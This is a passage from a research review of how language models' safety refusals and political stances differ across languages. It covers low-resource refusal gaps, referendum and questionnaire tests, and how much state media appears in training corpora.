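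The classifier was also trained only on English. If a model represents harm somewhat differently in Swahili, the classifier will miss part of the signal, and the AUC will understate what the model has learned. A classifier trained on Swahili look-alikes would show whether this is happening.

### Whether the results conflict

Aziz and colleagues first wrote that the representation of harm was present in low-resource languages and that only the threshold for refusing failed to transfer. Balani and Panda's results are hard to reconcile with that. The current version of Aziz and colleagues' paper claims only that a complete absence of the harm signal can't explain many of the failures. This is compatible with a weakened signal, which can still be good enough for their method to improve refusals. Their results with Qwen also fit this explanation, since the difference between its refusal rates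 for harmful and harmless requests rose by 32 points in Swahili and 23 in Amharic, where the signal was weakest.

Evidence on comprehension also suggests that easy comparisons make small models look better than they are. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters could identify the goal of 99.2% of requests in English, but only 10% to 48% in four lower-resource languages. A model that fails to identify a request's goal may still react to an alarming word in it.

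Other work supports the idea that refusals in different languages rely on much of the same internal mechanism. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* finds, in a test of 14 languages, that a refusal signal taken from English carries over to other languages. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026) traced the internal connections that are active when models refuse, and found that models were safer in languages that shared more of these connections with English. Strengthening the connections with a small amount of targeted training narrowed the gap.

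Detecting harm and refusing also appear to be separate steps. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* gives evidence that a model can internally represent a request as harmless and still refuse it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a model in English and several Indian languages. The signal for harm was nearly the same in every language, but the change that produces a refusal happened in later layers and was almost unrelated to that signal. A model can therefore detect harm equally well in two languages and refuse in only one.

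Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to reconciling the two cases in *LASA*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B safety training in English, Chinese and Korean with six standard methods. The share of Swahili MultiJail requests that got a harmful answer was 56% before this training and between 44% and 57% after it. They then added a small network and trained it, in the same three languages, to use the activity in a middle layer to judge whether a request was harmful. Activity in that layer depends more on a prompt's meaning than on its language. When the model conditioned its answers on that judgment, the harmful share in Swahili fell to 13%, without any Swahili safety data. Qwen had evidently learned enough Swahili in pretraining to refuse many more harmful requests than it had been refusing.

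But pretraining still set a limit. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the added network classified Swahili requests more accurately when the model did better on a general knowledge test in Swahili, though the improvement levelled off among the stronger models. So the main problem may well be pretraining when a model is very weak in a language, and safety training when it is fairly competent. If so, Shen and colleagues were probably right about Llama 2 in Kamba, but their conclusion would not extend to a current model in Swahili.

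### Deciding to refuse and writing the refusal

The researchers in the Hausa training study examined the refusals themselves. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on either 3,000 machine-translated examples that people had corrected, or those plus 7,000 uncorrected ones. They tried each dataset with fine-tuning alone and with fine-tuning followed by DPO. The quality score below rates the Hausa in the model's replies to harmful requests from 0 to 1.

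| Training | Over-refusal | Quality of Hausa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuning, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO, 3,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuning and DPO, 10,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.04 |

The paper concludes that safety training teaches a model when to refuse more easily than it teaches the model to write refusals in fluent Hausa. Fluency did lag, which fits the pretraining explanation, since 10,000 examples can't replace pretraining on a large amount of Hausa text.

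The evidence about when to refuse is weaker. Every version of the model, including the untrained one, scored 100% for refusing harmful requests in Hausa, but the judge could only choose between "safe" and "unsafe", so it probably counted garbled replies as refusals. Aziz and colleagues found that the same model refused only 23% of harmful requests in Swahili and 4% in Amharic. After DPO, the model's scores for over-refusal and quality were almost exactly what they had been before any training. It may have learned to refuse more selectively, or it may have gone back to producing poor Hausa.

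Adding the 7,000 uncorrected translations improved fine-tuning on both measures, so noisy safety data can be useful. But this changed the amount of data and its average quality at the same time. Isolating the effect of quality would have required comparing 3,000 corrected examples with 3,000 uncorrected ones.

### An experiment that could decide

None of these studies varied the quality of the pretraining text. Shen and colleagues changed its amount, and the others worked with models whose pretraining was already complete. A better experiment would vary the pretraining text and the safety data independently. It could start from a mainly English base model with published training data, and continue its pretraining on a language that the model has barely seen but that has plenty of good text, so that researchers can degrade some of it on purpose. The sizes here are only illustrative:

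| Text in the new language | Total tokens | Usable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and varied | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Noisy | 2 billion | 1 billion |
| Clean and varied, but less of it | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| Clean, from one source | 2 billion | 2 billion |

The main comparison is between clean and noisy text of the same total size. Noise also reduces the amount of usable text, and the smaller corpus controls for this. If the models trained on the noisy corpus and the smaller one behave alike, the noise did no harm beyond reducing the usable text. The last corpus would show whether one-sided text affects refusals when it is clean and plentiful.

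Each of the four models would then get one of two sets of safety data with the same number of examples, which avoids the weakness in the RefusEU comparison. One set would be entirely in English. The other would be half in English and half in the new language, with the new-language half written by native speakers because translation could soften it. Training each of the eight combinations three times, to average out chance differences between runs, would take 24 models. That is feasible at a small scale, since *Double Trouble* compared 40.

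The tests should use harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, and native speakers should grade the replies. The researchers should report separately how often the model follows the requests. They should test the model without a product's filters, which could affect the results. For each language, they would subtract the refusal rate on the look-alikes from the refusal rate on the harmful requests, then compare the difference in English with the difference in the new language. With 1,000 requests of each kind, the margin of error on each language's difference would be at most about 4.4 percentage points.

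If pretraining quality is the bottleneck, clean text should narrow the gap even with English-only safety data, and safety examples in the new language should do little for a model trained on noisy text. If safety training is the main cause, those examples should close most of the gap whether the pretraining text was clean or noisy. Yang and colleagues' results point to a third possibility, in which safety examples in the new language work well after clean pretraining but poorly after noisy pretraining. In that case, a developer would need to fix the pretraining text before adding the safety examples.

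## Measuring political framing across languages

Refusals are fairly easy to count, but political leaning is harder to measure because the result depends heavily on the kind of question the evaluator asks. Researchers mostly use four kinds of questions.

| Kind of question | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Left-right questionnaire | A lean on general principles, on a scale that suits comparing many models | Views that don't fit the scale, and responses to concrete proposals |
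| Real ballot question | Support for a specific law, with a known result to compare it with | Degrees of support, and whether the model is only recalling the result |
| Disputed territory | Whether an answer follows one side's official position | Everything outside the dispute |
| Open question graded for favourability | Tone and emphasis in ordinary answers | Whether the model's answer changed or only the grader's standard |

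### Left-right questionnaires

The most popular questionnaire is the Political Compass, an online test with 62 statements on subjects such as markets, authority, religion and sex. The respondent picks one of four options, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Each option has a weight, and the weights add up to two scores between −10 and 10:

economic score = (sum of economic weights)/8 + 0.38

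social score = (sum of social weights)/19.5 + 2.41

Low scores mean left-wing on the first axis and libertarian on the second.

Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, gave the test to seven open models in 14 languages, wording the instruction that accompanied each statement in 11 ways. Every model's scores differed significantly between languages on both axes. English answers leaned furthest to the libertarian left, especially in the larger models. Turkish, Slovenian, Polish and Persian answers tended to stay nearer the centre or move towards the authoritarian right.

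The larger models also had more pairs of languages with significantly different scores. On the social axis, the number rose from 28 of 91 pairs for the small Aya Expanse model to 53 for the large one. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that larger models have political leanings that are more distinct in each language. But the large model's scores were also clustered more tightly, on the libertarian left. Its answers probably just varied less with the wording, which makes small gaps between languages easier to detect.

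Missing answers may account for part of the Persian result. The large Aya model left an average of 24.8 statements unanswered in Persian and 0.7 in English, according to the paper's table (the text gives these figures as percentages). If an unanswered statement adds nothing to the sum, it pulls the scores towards 0.38 and 2.41, away from the libertarian left. Missing answers can't explain the Turkish result, since the same model left only 1.3 statements unanswered in Turkish.

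A newer test contradicts the finding about English. In *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Mistral Large all scored further to the libertarian left in French than in English. GPT-5.2's economic score was −5.7 in English and −7.4 in French. The much older GPT-3.5 showed the opposite pattern, scoring −5.7 in English and −0.9 in French.

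Twelve of the 13 clearest shifts remained when the researchers used new machine translations of the questionnaire, so the official translations do not explain most of them. But when the researchers reworded the English statements, the economic scores of four of the five models moved to the right by 0.9 to 2.5 points, as much as they moved with most changes of language. With a different questionnaire, some shifts disappeared and other models shifted. Results from a single questionnaire are therefore weak evidence that a language such as French makes a model more left-wing.

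Weeber and colleagues dropped nine of their 15 models because the models' answers changed too much with the wording. They tested the other six on 239 statements in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian, taken from voting advice applications, which are websites that match voters with parties. Overall, answers in the other four languages did not differ significantly from those in English, though answers in German, Spanish and Italian were more favourable to environmental protection. Answers differed much more between models than between languages.

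Training two of the models towards the left or the right on English party manifestos moved their opinions by almost the same amount in all five languages, which is good evidence that the models don't hold separate opinions in each language. The result may not hold for languages that are less closely related or have less training text.

### The same ballots in four languages

Switzerland publishes an official booklet for each federal referendum in German, French, Italian and Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. Evaluators can therefore test models on real political questions with official translations. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) tested nine leading models on 48 federal votes held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main test, Barmettler gave each model the booklet's short summary and asked for only a yes or no answer. Gemini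 3.1 Pro refused 98% of the German questions, so Barmettler left it out of the comparison.

The table shows the share of votes on which a model gave the same answer in every language, and how often it answered yes in each.

| Model | Consistency | Yes, German | Yes, French | Yes, Italian | Yes, Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
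| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 83.3% | 45% | 52% | 51% | 46% |
| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 81.2% | 54% | 60% | 56% | 58% |
| Command A | 77.1% | 50% | 50% | 40% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Scores in the low 80s say little, since random variation alone could produce them. Only Llama and Mistral had statistically significant differences between languages.

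GPT-5.4 may have been consistent because it had memorized the vote results rather than because its judgment was steady. Its German answers matched the actual result in 47 of the 48 votes, and a model that had memorized the results would give the same answer in every language. Barmettler checked for this by comparing votes held before and after each model's release and found no significant drop. But only Llama and Command A had enough later votes to report, with eight each, so the check provides little evidence about GPT-5.4.

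Mistral's change from 17% yes in German to 82% in Romansh is the most striking result and the most fragile. Mistral refused 42% of the Romansh questions, and the yes rate covers only the other 28 or so. If a is the share of questions a model answers and y is the share of those answers that are yes, its yes rate with no refusals would have been somewhere between

a·y and a·y + (1 − a)

For Mistral in Romansh, this gives a range of 48% (0.58 × 0.82) to 90%. Even the lower figure is well above 17%, so some difference from German is likely, but its size is unknown. The Romansh prompts also kept the title and date of each vote in German, which may have confused the model.

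Mistral's 50% consistency score depends heavily on its Romansh answers. It answered yes to about 23 questions in Romansh but only eight in German, so at least 15 of its 24 inconsistent votes pair a Romansh yes with a German no. Even without Romansh, at least ten votes would be inconsistent, because Mistral answered yes to about 18 questions in Italian, ten more than in German.

Refusals varied with context as well as language. Gemini refused 54% of the short questions in Romansh and 98% in German, but only 13% of the German questions when it received the full booklet. Grok refused more often when it received more text, mainly in French. A consistency score that excludes refusals can show when a model gives opposite answers in two languages, but not when it answers in only one of them.

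A model can answer yes more often without shifting left or right. In German, Grok rejected 91% of the proposals where yes was the progressive answer and 94% of those where it was the conservative one, so its answers seem to favour the status quo. Mistral had a similar pattern, so its extra yes answers in Romansh could reflect support for change of any kind.

Barmettler also gave 66 models a Swiss voting advice questionnaire, in German only, and they agreed most with the parties of the left. On the ballots, most of the eight models in the table agreed more with parties of the centre and centre-right. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its choices on the ballots. The change from four answer options to two may explain some of the drop in agreement, but probably not the change in which parties the models agreed with most. An evaluator who finds a leftward shift on a questionnaire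 should not assume that the model would judge actual laws differently.

### Questions about disputed territory

For a territorial dispute, the obvious languages to compare are those of the two sides. For example, *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asks about the Aegean islands in Turkish and Greek, then translates the answers into English before a language model labels their stance.

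In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, Ko (2026) gave 17 models only ten prompts about Taiwan, in Traditional Chinese and English, including "Is Taiwan a country?" and "When is Taiwan's National Day?" An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and contained none of the listed phrases associated with the Chinese government. Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, reports that 15 of the 17 models showed language bias.

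Ko's own results table shows 12 models whose results differed between the two languages, not 15. Five other models had the same result in both languages on every prompt. The figure of 15 seems to count every model without a perfect score, including DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3 Max, which failed all ten prompts in both languages. Of the 12 that differed, seven did so by a single point in their total score.

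Only DeepSeek Chat showed a statistically significant difference between languages (p = 0.046), with five passes in Chinese and one in English. But that test uses an approximation that works poorly with so few prompts. Four prompts had different results in the two languages, all in the same direction, and the exact probability of a result this one-sided by chance is 2 × 0.5⁴, or 12.5%. So the benchmark doesn't reliably establish a language difference for any single model.

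The scoring treats one political stance as correct. Results can still be compared between languages because the same standard applies to both, but very different answers all count as failures. A model fails if it repeats Beijing's claim, declines to discuss politics, returns an error or describes the dispute without taking Taiwan's side. A balanced answer could fail for quoting Beijing's phrase "province of China". A change from pass to fail may therefore reflect a changed stance, a refusal or a more neutral answer. Separate labels for supporting each side, describing both and refusing would distinguish these cases.

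Ko suggests that Chinese developers may have tuned their models to promote Beijing's views to English speakers, since DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 2.5 and Kimi K2.5 did worse in English. But Qwen and Kimi did worse by only one prompt, and another Chinese model, MiniMax M2, did better in English. *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, found the opposite pattern. It used 1,200 open questions based on news stories, with names, places and dates removed. Answers with Chinese state framing were most common in Simplified Chinese, less common in Traditional Chinese and nearly absent in English. The two studies tested different models and very different questions, so both patterns could be real, but Ko's explanation has little support.

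### Favourable and unfavourable accounts

Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (2025), in *Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, tested which countries' accounts of history models prefer. They collected 109 events, each involving two of four powers (the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union), and wrote an account from each side. A model could choose either account, or call both equally correct or both misleading. They ran the test in English and in machine translations into Chinese, Russian and French, and report that language made only a marginal difference.

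Some changes don't show in their averages. The table shows how many times each model chose the American account of the 14 events involving the United States and China.

| Model | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 11 | 8 |
| GigaChat-Max | 10 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 4 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 6 |

The totals are almost equal, at 29 and 28, because two models moved away from the American account and two moved towards it. With only 14 events, differences of two or three could be chance. The data therefore show no shared shift towards China's account in Chinese, but they can't rule out sizeable shifts in single models. The prompt sometimes mattered more than the language. When the English prompt stated which country each account came from, GigaChat, a Russian model, chose the American account twice instead of ten times.

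In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models, now outdated, to describe 3,991 political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. They used ordinary requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model then rated how favourable its description was, from "very negative" to "very positive". Answers in English, French and Spanish had similar patterns. Those in Chinese were harsher on China's critics, and those in Russian were more critical of the West.

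This method can detect a slant that a model would never state as an opinion. But each model also graded its own text in the language of the question, so a difference between languages could come from the descriptions or from the grading. Using one grader for all languages, with native speakers checking its grades, would separate the two causes.

A favourability score also mixes the choice of words with the choice of facts. One description of Snowden might mention the privacy debate his leaks started, and another the criminal charges against him. Every sentence in both could be accurate and neutral, yet the second would probably get a lower score. In Smirnov's two analyses of the Ukrainian document, by contrast, the facts were much the same but the evaluation changed. To tell these cases apart, an evaluator can list the factual claims in each answer, note which ones appear in only one language,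 and compare the wording of the shared ones. Huang and colleagues scored the selection of information separately from slogans and emotional language, but their final label combined all five of their scores, so readers can't tell from a headline rate which kind of slant changed.

### Amount of text, speakers' politics or developer

The widest test of whether a model's answers follow the politics of a language's speakers concerns the war in Ukraine. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) gave GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements in 112 languages. Each language's score is the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100. The score was negative in every language, which means the models leaned towards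 Ukraine. The lean was strongest in Ukrainian (−70.5), weaker in Swedish (−53.9), Russian (−45.0) and Mandarin (−42.7), and weakest in Sango (−27.3), a language of the Central African Republic.

Chupilkin then averaged the scores of each country's official languages. Countries with more Russia-leaning scores had more favourable public opinion of Russia (a correlation of 0.57 across 35 countries) and supported Ukraine less in United Nations votes (0.38 across 183). They also gave less aid relative to the size of their economies (−0.71 across 41). These relationships held for all three models.

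The amount of text in each language could explain some of this, but Chupilkin did not test for it. A model trained on little Sango text may give noncommittal or haphazard answers, which would move the balance towards zero and make Sango look more pro-Russian. Several countries at the pro-Russian end of the ranking, such as Mali, the Maldives and Laos, have official languages with little text online. But Latvia, Lithuania and Estonia were among the most pro-Ukrainian countries, although their languages have far less text than Russian or Mandarin. Speakers' politics fits that part of the ranking much better than the amount of text does.

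Other results also suggest that scarcity of text matters mainly where a model understands the language poorly. In *Bias Beyond Borders* (2026), the average scores for Amharic and Northern Sotho on a 62-statement test had the opposite sign from the English score. But scores also varied among languages with plenty of text, from nearly zero in Spanish to −2.5 in Portuguese, which the amount of text can hardly explain. Researchers can check comprehension by asking factual questions alongside the disputed ones, as *A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) does for East Asian disputes. If a model gets basic facts wrong in a language, its political answers in that language are weak evidence of its stance.

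Speakers' politics doesn't explain every difference between a model's answers in different languages either. German- and French-speaking Swiss often vote differently, but the models' German and French answers did not tend to differ on the same referendums as the voters. With 48 referendums, Barmettler had only about a 55% chance of detecting a modest link between the two.

The developer's influence seems to depend on the subject. Buyl and colleagues found clear differences between models from China, Russia, Arabic-speaking countries and the West, and all six Chinese models failed at least four of Ko's prompts in each language. But Barmettler found no difference by country of origin on Swiss domestic policy. Models also don't always favour their own country's side. GigaChat, a Russian model, preferred the American account to the Soviet one for 16 of 25 events in English. Developers may shape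 answers mostly on subjects their governments treat as sensitive, through post-training or filters as well as their choice of training text.

One-sided pretraining text may explain why a model's answers about the war in Ukraine resemble the politics of a language's speakers, and Waight and colleagues make a similar case for Chinese. But a model could also pick up those politics from the people who rate its answers, and Chupilkin's correlations can't separate the two explanations.

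## Tracing political answers to state media in the training text

Some researchers start from the training text instead of the answers. They measure how much of the text governments control, then test how the government-controlled text affects a model.

### How much state media the collections hold

In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb2 and its English counterpart, FineWeb, for pages from outlets listed in State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media. They found 118 million articles in 114 languages and released them as the WorldStateMedia dataset. State Media Monitor rates each outlet's funding, ownership and editorial control, and the researchers reduced its seven ratings to two, "controlled" and "independent". They class the BBC, for example, as an independent state outlet.

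The first column of figures below gives state media's share of all pages in a language. The other two divide the state media pages by type of outlet. They don't always add up to 100%, because some outlets have no rating.

| Language | State media, share of all pages | Controlled | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 0.0% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% | 0.0% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 1.6% |
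| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 4.2% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 97.4% |
| Māori | 6.8% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Russian | 1.0% | 94.0% | 4.2% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% | 24.7% |

Controlled outlets supply at least 10.4% of Uyghur pages and 4.7% of Belarusian ones, but only about 0.15% of Chinese ones. Much of this difference comes from how many pages each language has. FineWeb2 has 636 million Chinese pages and only 166,000 Uyghur ones, so fewer than 30,000 state media pages make up more than a sixth of the Uyghur text.

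A high share of state media in a language doesn't show which government produced it. Nigeria's state outlets contributed just 323 pages in languages other than English, so the roughly 40,000 Hausa articles almost certainly come from foreign public broadcasters. The Uyghur figure is harder to interpret. Since 2025 the database has rated the US Agency for Global Media as controlled. That agency funds Radio Free Asia, which for years published Uyghur-language reporting that was very critical of Beijing. Li and colleagues don't break the Uyghur pages down by country, so those pages may contain Chinese government text, American-funded criticism of that government, or both.

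Controlled outlets supplied 39% of English state media pages in 2013 and 93% in mid-2025. Their share jumped first in 2016, when the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, and again from late 2024, when pages from independent outlets fell several-fold while those from controlled outlets changed far less. Li and colleagues attribute the second jump to independent publishers blocking the crawlers that collect web text.

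The controlled share of state media reached 93% mainly because independent outlets nearly disappeared, falling from 0.22% of all English pages to 0.01%. Controlled outlets rose only from about 0.14% to 0.18%, and state media as a whole shrank from 0.36% to 0.19%. A model trained on the newest crawl will be exposed to hardly more controlled state media than before, but to very little of the public broadcasting that might contradict it. These figures apply the 2025 ratings to every year. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises, from 33% to 82%.

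Financial differences between state and independent outlets probably also affect how much of each ends up in training data. Waight and colleagues point out that state-owned outlets have avoided the financial pressure on commercial news, which may be why they often have no paywall. Meanwhile, independent newspapers are suing AI companies to keep their articles out of training data.

### Official wording on other people's websites

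The 0.2% for Chinese covers only pages on the outlets' own sites, and many other sites reuse their text. Waight and colleagues therefore searched for the text itself in the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX, an open collection that merges mC4 with several editions of OSCAR. They compared these documents with two collections of what they call "state-coordinated media". One contained about 530,000 articles from party and commercial newspapers that earlier research had traced to government scripts. The other contained about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the ideas of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

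They split each document into overlapping sequences of five words. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the similarity of two documents is

similarity = shared sequences / √(a × b)

where a and b are the numbers of sequences in each. A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match, so two documents with 500 sequences each would have to share 100. To check this threshold, two research assistants read pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3. One judged that 86% of them involved copying, the other 95%.

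About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64%. Documents about football or the weather matched at roughly that rate. The rate was higher for documents that mention political leaders or institutions, ranging from 3.3% to 24%, and was highest for those that mention plenums of the Communist Party's Central Committee. Only 12% of the matched documents came from a known government or news site. Some teams remove state propaganda, as TildeOpen's developers did with Russian material, but filtering by web address alone would miss most of this text.

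When Waight and colleagues counted both sources by matching wording, state-coordinated media had about 12 times as many matches as Chinese Wikipedia. *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?*, a page on the project's website, gives a ratio of about 41, which overstates the contrast because it compares the 1.64% of documents that match state media's wording with the share that come from Chinese Wikipedia's domain.

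A match is evidence of shared wording, but it doesn't identify who wrote the page or why. Most matched documents are not reprints, and the research assistants often found that a page combined several items and so had no single subject. Chinese officials standardise the language for party meetings, so anyone who writes about a plenum is likely to repeat some of it. A page by a critic who quotes a communiqué at length could also match.

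### Phrases that commercial models have memorised

The companies behind commercial models might have filtered this text out, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' output. They selected 1,000 20-word phrases typical of the state-coordinated collections and 1,000 typical of the rest of CulturaX, then gave the first ten words of each to five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They counted a phrase as memorised if the number of single-character edits needed to turn the model's continuation into the real ending was less than 0.4 times the length of the longer one.

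The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, at least as high a rate as for the ordinary phrases. The ordinary phrases were a demanding comparison because the memorised examples that the paper prints are mostly copyright notices and disclaimers, which Chinese websites often copy from one another.

A model could also complete a formulaic phrase by guessing, without having seen it in training. Waight and colleagues estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones, which makes guessing a less likely explanation. They got similar results with longer phrases and with randomly chosen passages from scripted articles. So the models have very probably seen text of this kind, though a model can complete a slogan without favouring the government that wrote it.

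According to *Memorization Evidence*, also on the project's website, ten newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, have memorised more of these phrases than the older ones had. Larger models tend to memorise more, but the researchers also changed the test. They told the newer models to continue the text without comment, allowed them four times as much output, and accepted a match anywhere in it. They applied the looser matching to the old answers too, but those were shorter, so they offered fewer chances to match. Comparing state and ordinary phrases within one model is therefore more reliable than comparing generations of models.

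### Adding state media to a model's training

The strongest causal evidence comes from an experiment in which Waight and colleagues changed the training text. They further pretrained Llama 2 13B, whose original training data contained very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 documents from one of three Chinese collections. Every version then received the same English instruction training so that it could answer questions. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare each version's answers to 144 questions about China with those of a baseline that had the instruction training but no extra pretraining.

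The table describes the collections and summarises each version's answer, in Chinese, to the question of whether China is an autocracy.

| Extra pretraining text | Matched to the scripted news by | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | Yes, power lies with the central government |
| General web text from CulturaX | Length | Yes, under the leadership of the Communist Party |
| State-controlled news without a script | Topic, year and length | No, it is a socialist state with a hybrid system |
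| Government-scripted news | – | No, it is a democracy |

After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more pro-government answer in almost 80% of comparisons with the baseline. With 144 questions, the margin of error is about 6.5 points. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable to the government, but by less.

In the audits of commercial models, text, post-training and raters may all differ between languages. In this experiment, the starting model, the amount of text and the later training were the same, so the gap between the versions must come from the documents. The general web text shows how much of the shift comes from training on more Chinese of any kind. The unscripted news shows how much comes from training on coverage of the same subjects in newspapers that the state also controls. The scripted articles had an effect beyond both. Many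 newspapers print the same script, so these articles probably repeat their wording more, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that repetition from the effect of what the articles claim.

The result also helps to separate the effect of one-sided text from that of noisy text. The web text was presumably the noisiest of the three collections, yet it changed the answers less than the well-edited scripted news did. Quality filters don't stop such news, since researchers find state media in FineWeb, FineWeb2 and CulturaX, which are all filtered.

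An example from Li and colleagues shows why better quality filters wouldn't help. In English, a Russian outlet writes that "the Crimea peninsula rejoined Russia" and a Ukrainian one that "Russia annexed Ukraine's Crimea peninsula". Both sentences are fluent, so a quality score can't distinguish between the two governments' accounts. It also can't correct the imbalance in volume. After removing duplicates, Li and colleagues had 215,984 English articles from controlled Russian outlets and 4,066 from Ukrainian ones.

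This experiment differs from real training in the order and concentration of the documents. Llama 2 was trained on the Chinese documents at the end of its pretraining, and models tend to be influenced most by the last text they are trained on. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, an article by the same researchers, advises caution about the result for this reason. State-coordinated media was also far more concentrated in the experiment, since only about 105 of 6,400 Chinese documents selected at random from CulturaX would match it. However, CulturaX contains almost 500 times as many matching documents in total as the 6,400 that were enough to produce the result.

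The researchers also used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, and they gave the model none of the political safety training that a commercial developer might add. The 80% figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, counting a small change in tone the same as a reversal. The experiment shows that state-scripted text can shift a model's answers, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect in ChatGPT or Claude.

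The shift was largest when the questions were in Chinese. Scripted news in simplified Chinese, the script of the mainland, also affected answers in traditional Chinese, Japanese and, to a lesser extent, Korean, which share progressively fewer tokens with it. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* has an interactive version of these results. English answers changed too. This fits the partial transfer between languages described at the start, so if commercial models learned from the same kind of text, their answers should favor the Chinese government more in Chinese than in English.

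### The same questions in Chinese and English

To test the prediction, Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 political questions in both languages. They translated each answer into the other language so that nine research assistants could compare the two without knowing which prompt had produced which. For the 70 questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time. For 191 questions about other subjects, they did so 52.8% of the time, about what chance would produce, so GPT-3.5 was not simply more positive about everything in Chinese.

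When an LLM judge compared answers to a larger set of questions, it rated the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China in 68.8% of comparisons for Claude 3 Sonnet and 88.2% for the larger Claude 3 Opus. The figures for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were 72.6% and 84.0%. Correcting the judge's errors with human labels barely changed the results.

These audits don't show who wrote the text behind the difference. Chinese citizens may write more favourably about their country than foreigners do, without being told to. Censorship may matter more than propaganda, since deleting criticism also leaves a more favourable corpus. The people who rated the models' Chinese answers in post-training may have preferred a milder tone. National pride alone is a somewhat less likely explanation, because several models were also more favourable to Russia and North Korea in Chinese, in up to 77.8% of comparisons.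 That would fit the position of Chinese state media, though ordinary Chinese writers may share it.

*Model Audit* reports a repeat of the audit with nine newer models, all of which still favoured China more in Chinese than in English. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro had the smallest gap, at 59%, where 50% would mean no gap. But its English answers were already strongly pro-China and described the country's political system as a "whole-process people's democracy".

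*Cross-Model Audit* makes this visible by placing every model's answers in both languages on a single scale. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a common way to rank competitors from pairwise contests. Each competitor has a strength, and the chance that A wins against B is

P(A wins) = strength of A / (strength of A + strength of B)

DeepSeek V4 Pro's strength was about 40 times the average, so its answer would be the more pro-China one in about 98% (40/41) of comparisons with an average competitor. A model that takes the government's side in both languages, as this one does, can still get a high consistency score. Chinese-language text alone probably can't explain such a strong lean in English, so the developer's post-training may well have contributed.

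The newer audit also excluded every question that a model refused to answer in either language, which removed more than a fifth of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Under the original rules, a refusal usually lost to a real answer. The results for these two models therefore cover only the questions they answered in both languages.

### Questions from real users

Researchers' questions, such as whether a leader is a dictator, may not resemble what people ask. Waight and colleagues therefore took 822 prompts mentioning Xi or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. The older models from OpenAI and Anthropic again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

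They also estimated from a hand-labelled sample that about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat opened with a prompt about Chinese politics. Roughly half of these prompts were requests for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or a text for work, and 30% were requests for information or an opinion. This makes the effect more relevant to ordinary users, but it doesn't narrow down the cause. Someone who needs an essay for a Chinese school may want the official line, so a model that supplies it in Chinese could be adapting to the request.

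### Thirty-seven countries

China might be a special case, so the last of the six studies compares countries. Waight and colleagues looked for countries where at least 70% of the world's speakers of the official language live, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan and Iceland. In such a country, one government's media policy affects most of the text in the language. They found 37 whose languages commercial models could handle well enough, and asked the models roughly 134 questions about each country's leaders and institutions, in English and in the local language. They compared the results with the World Press Freedom Index, an annual ranking by Reporters Without Borders.

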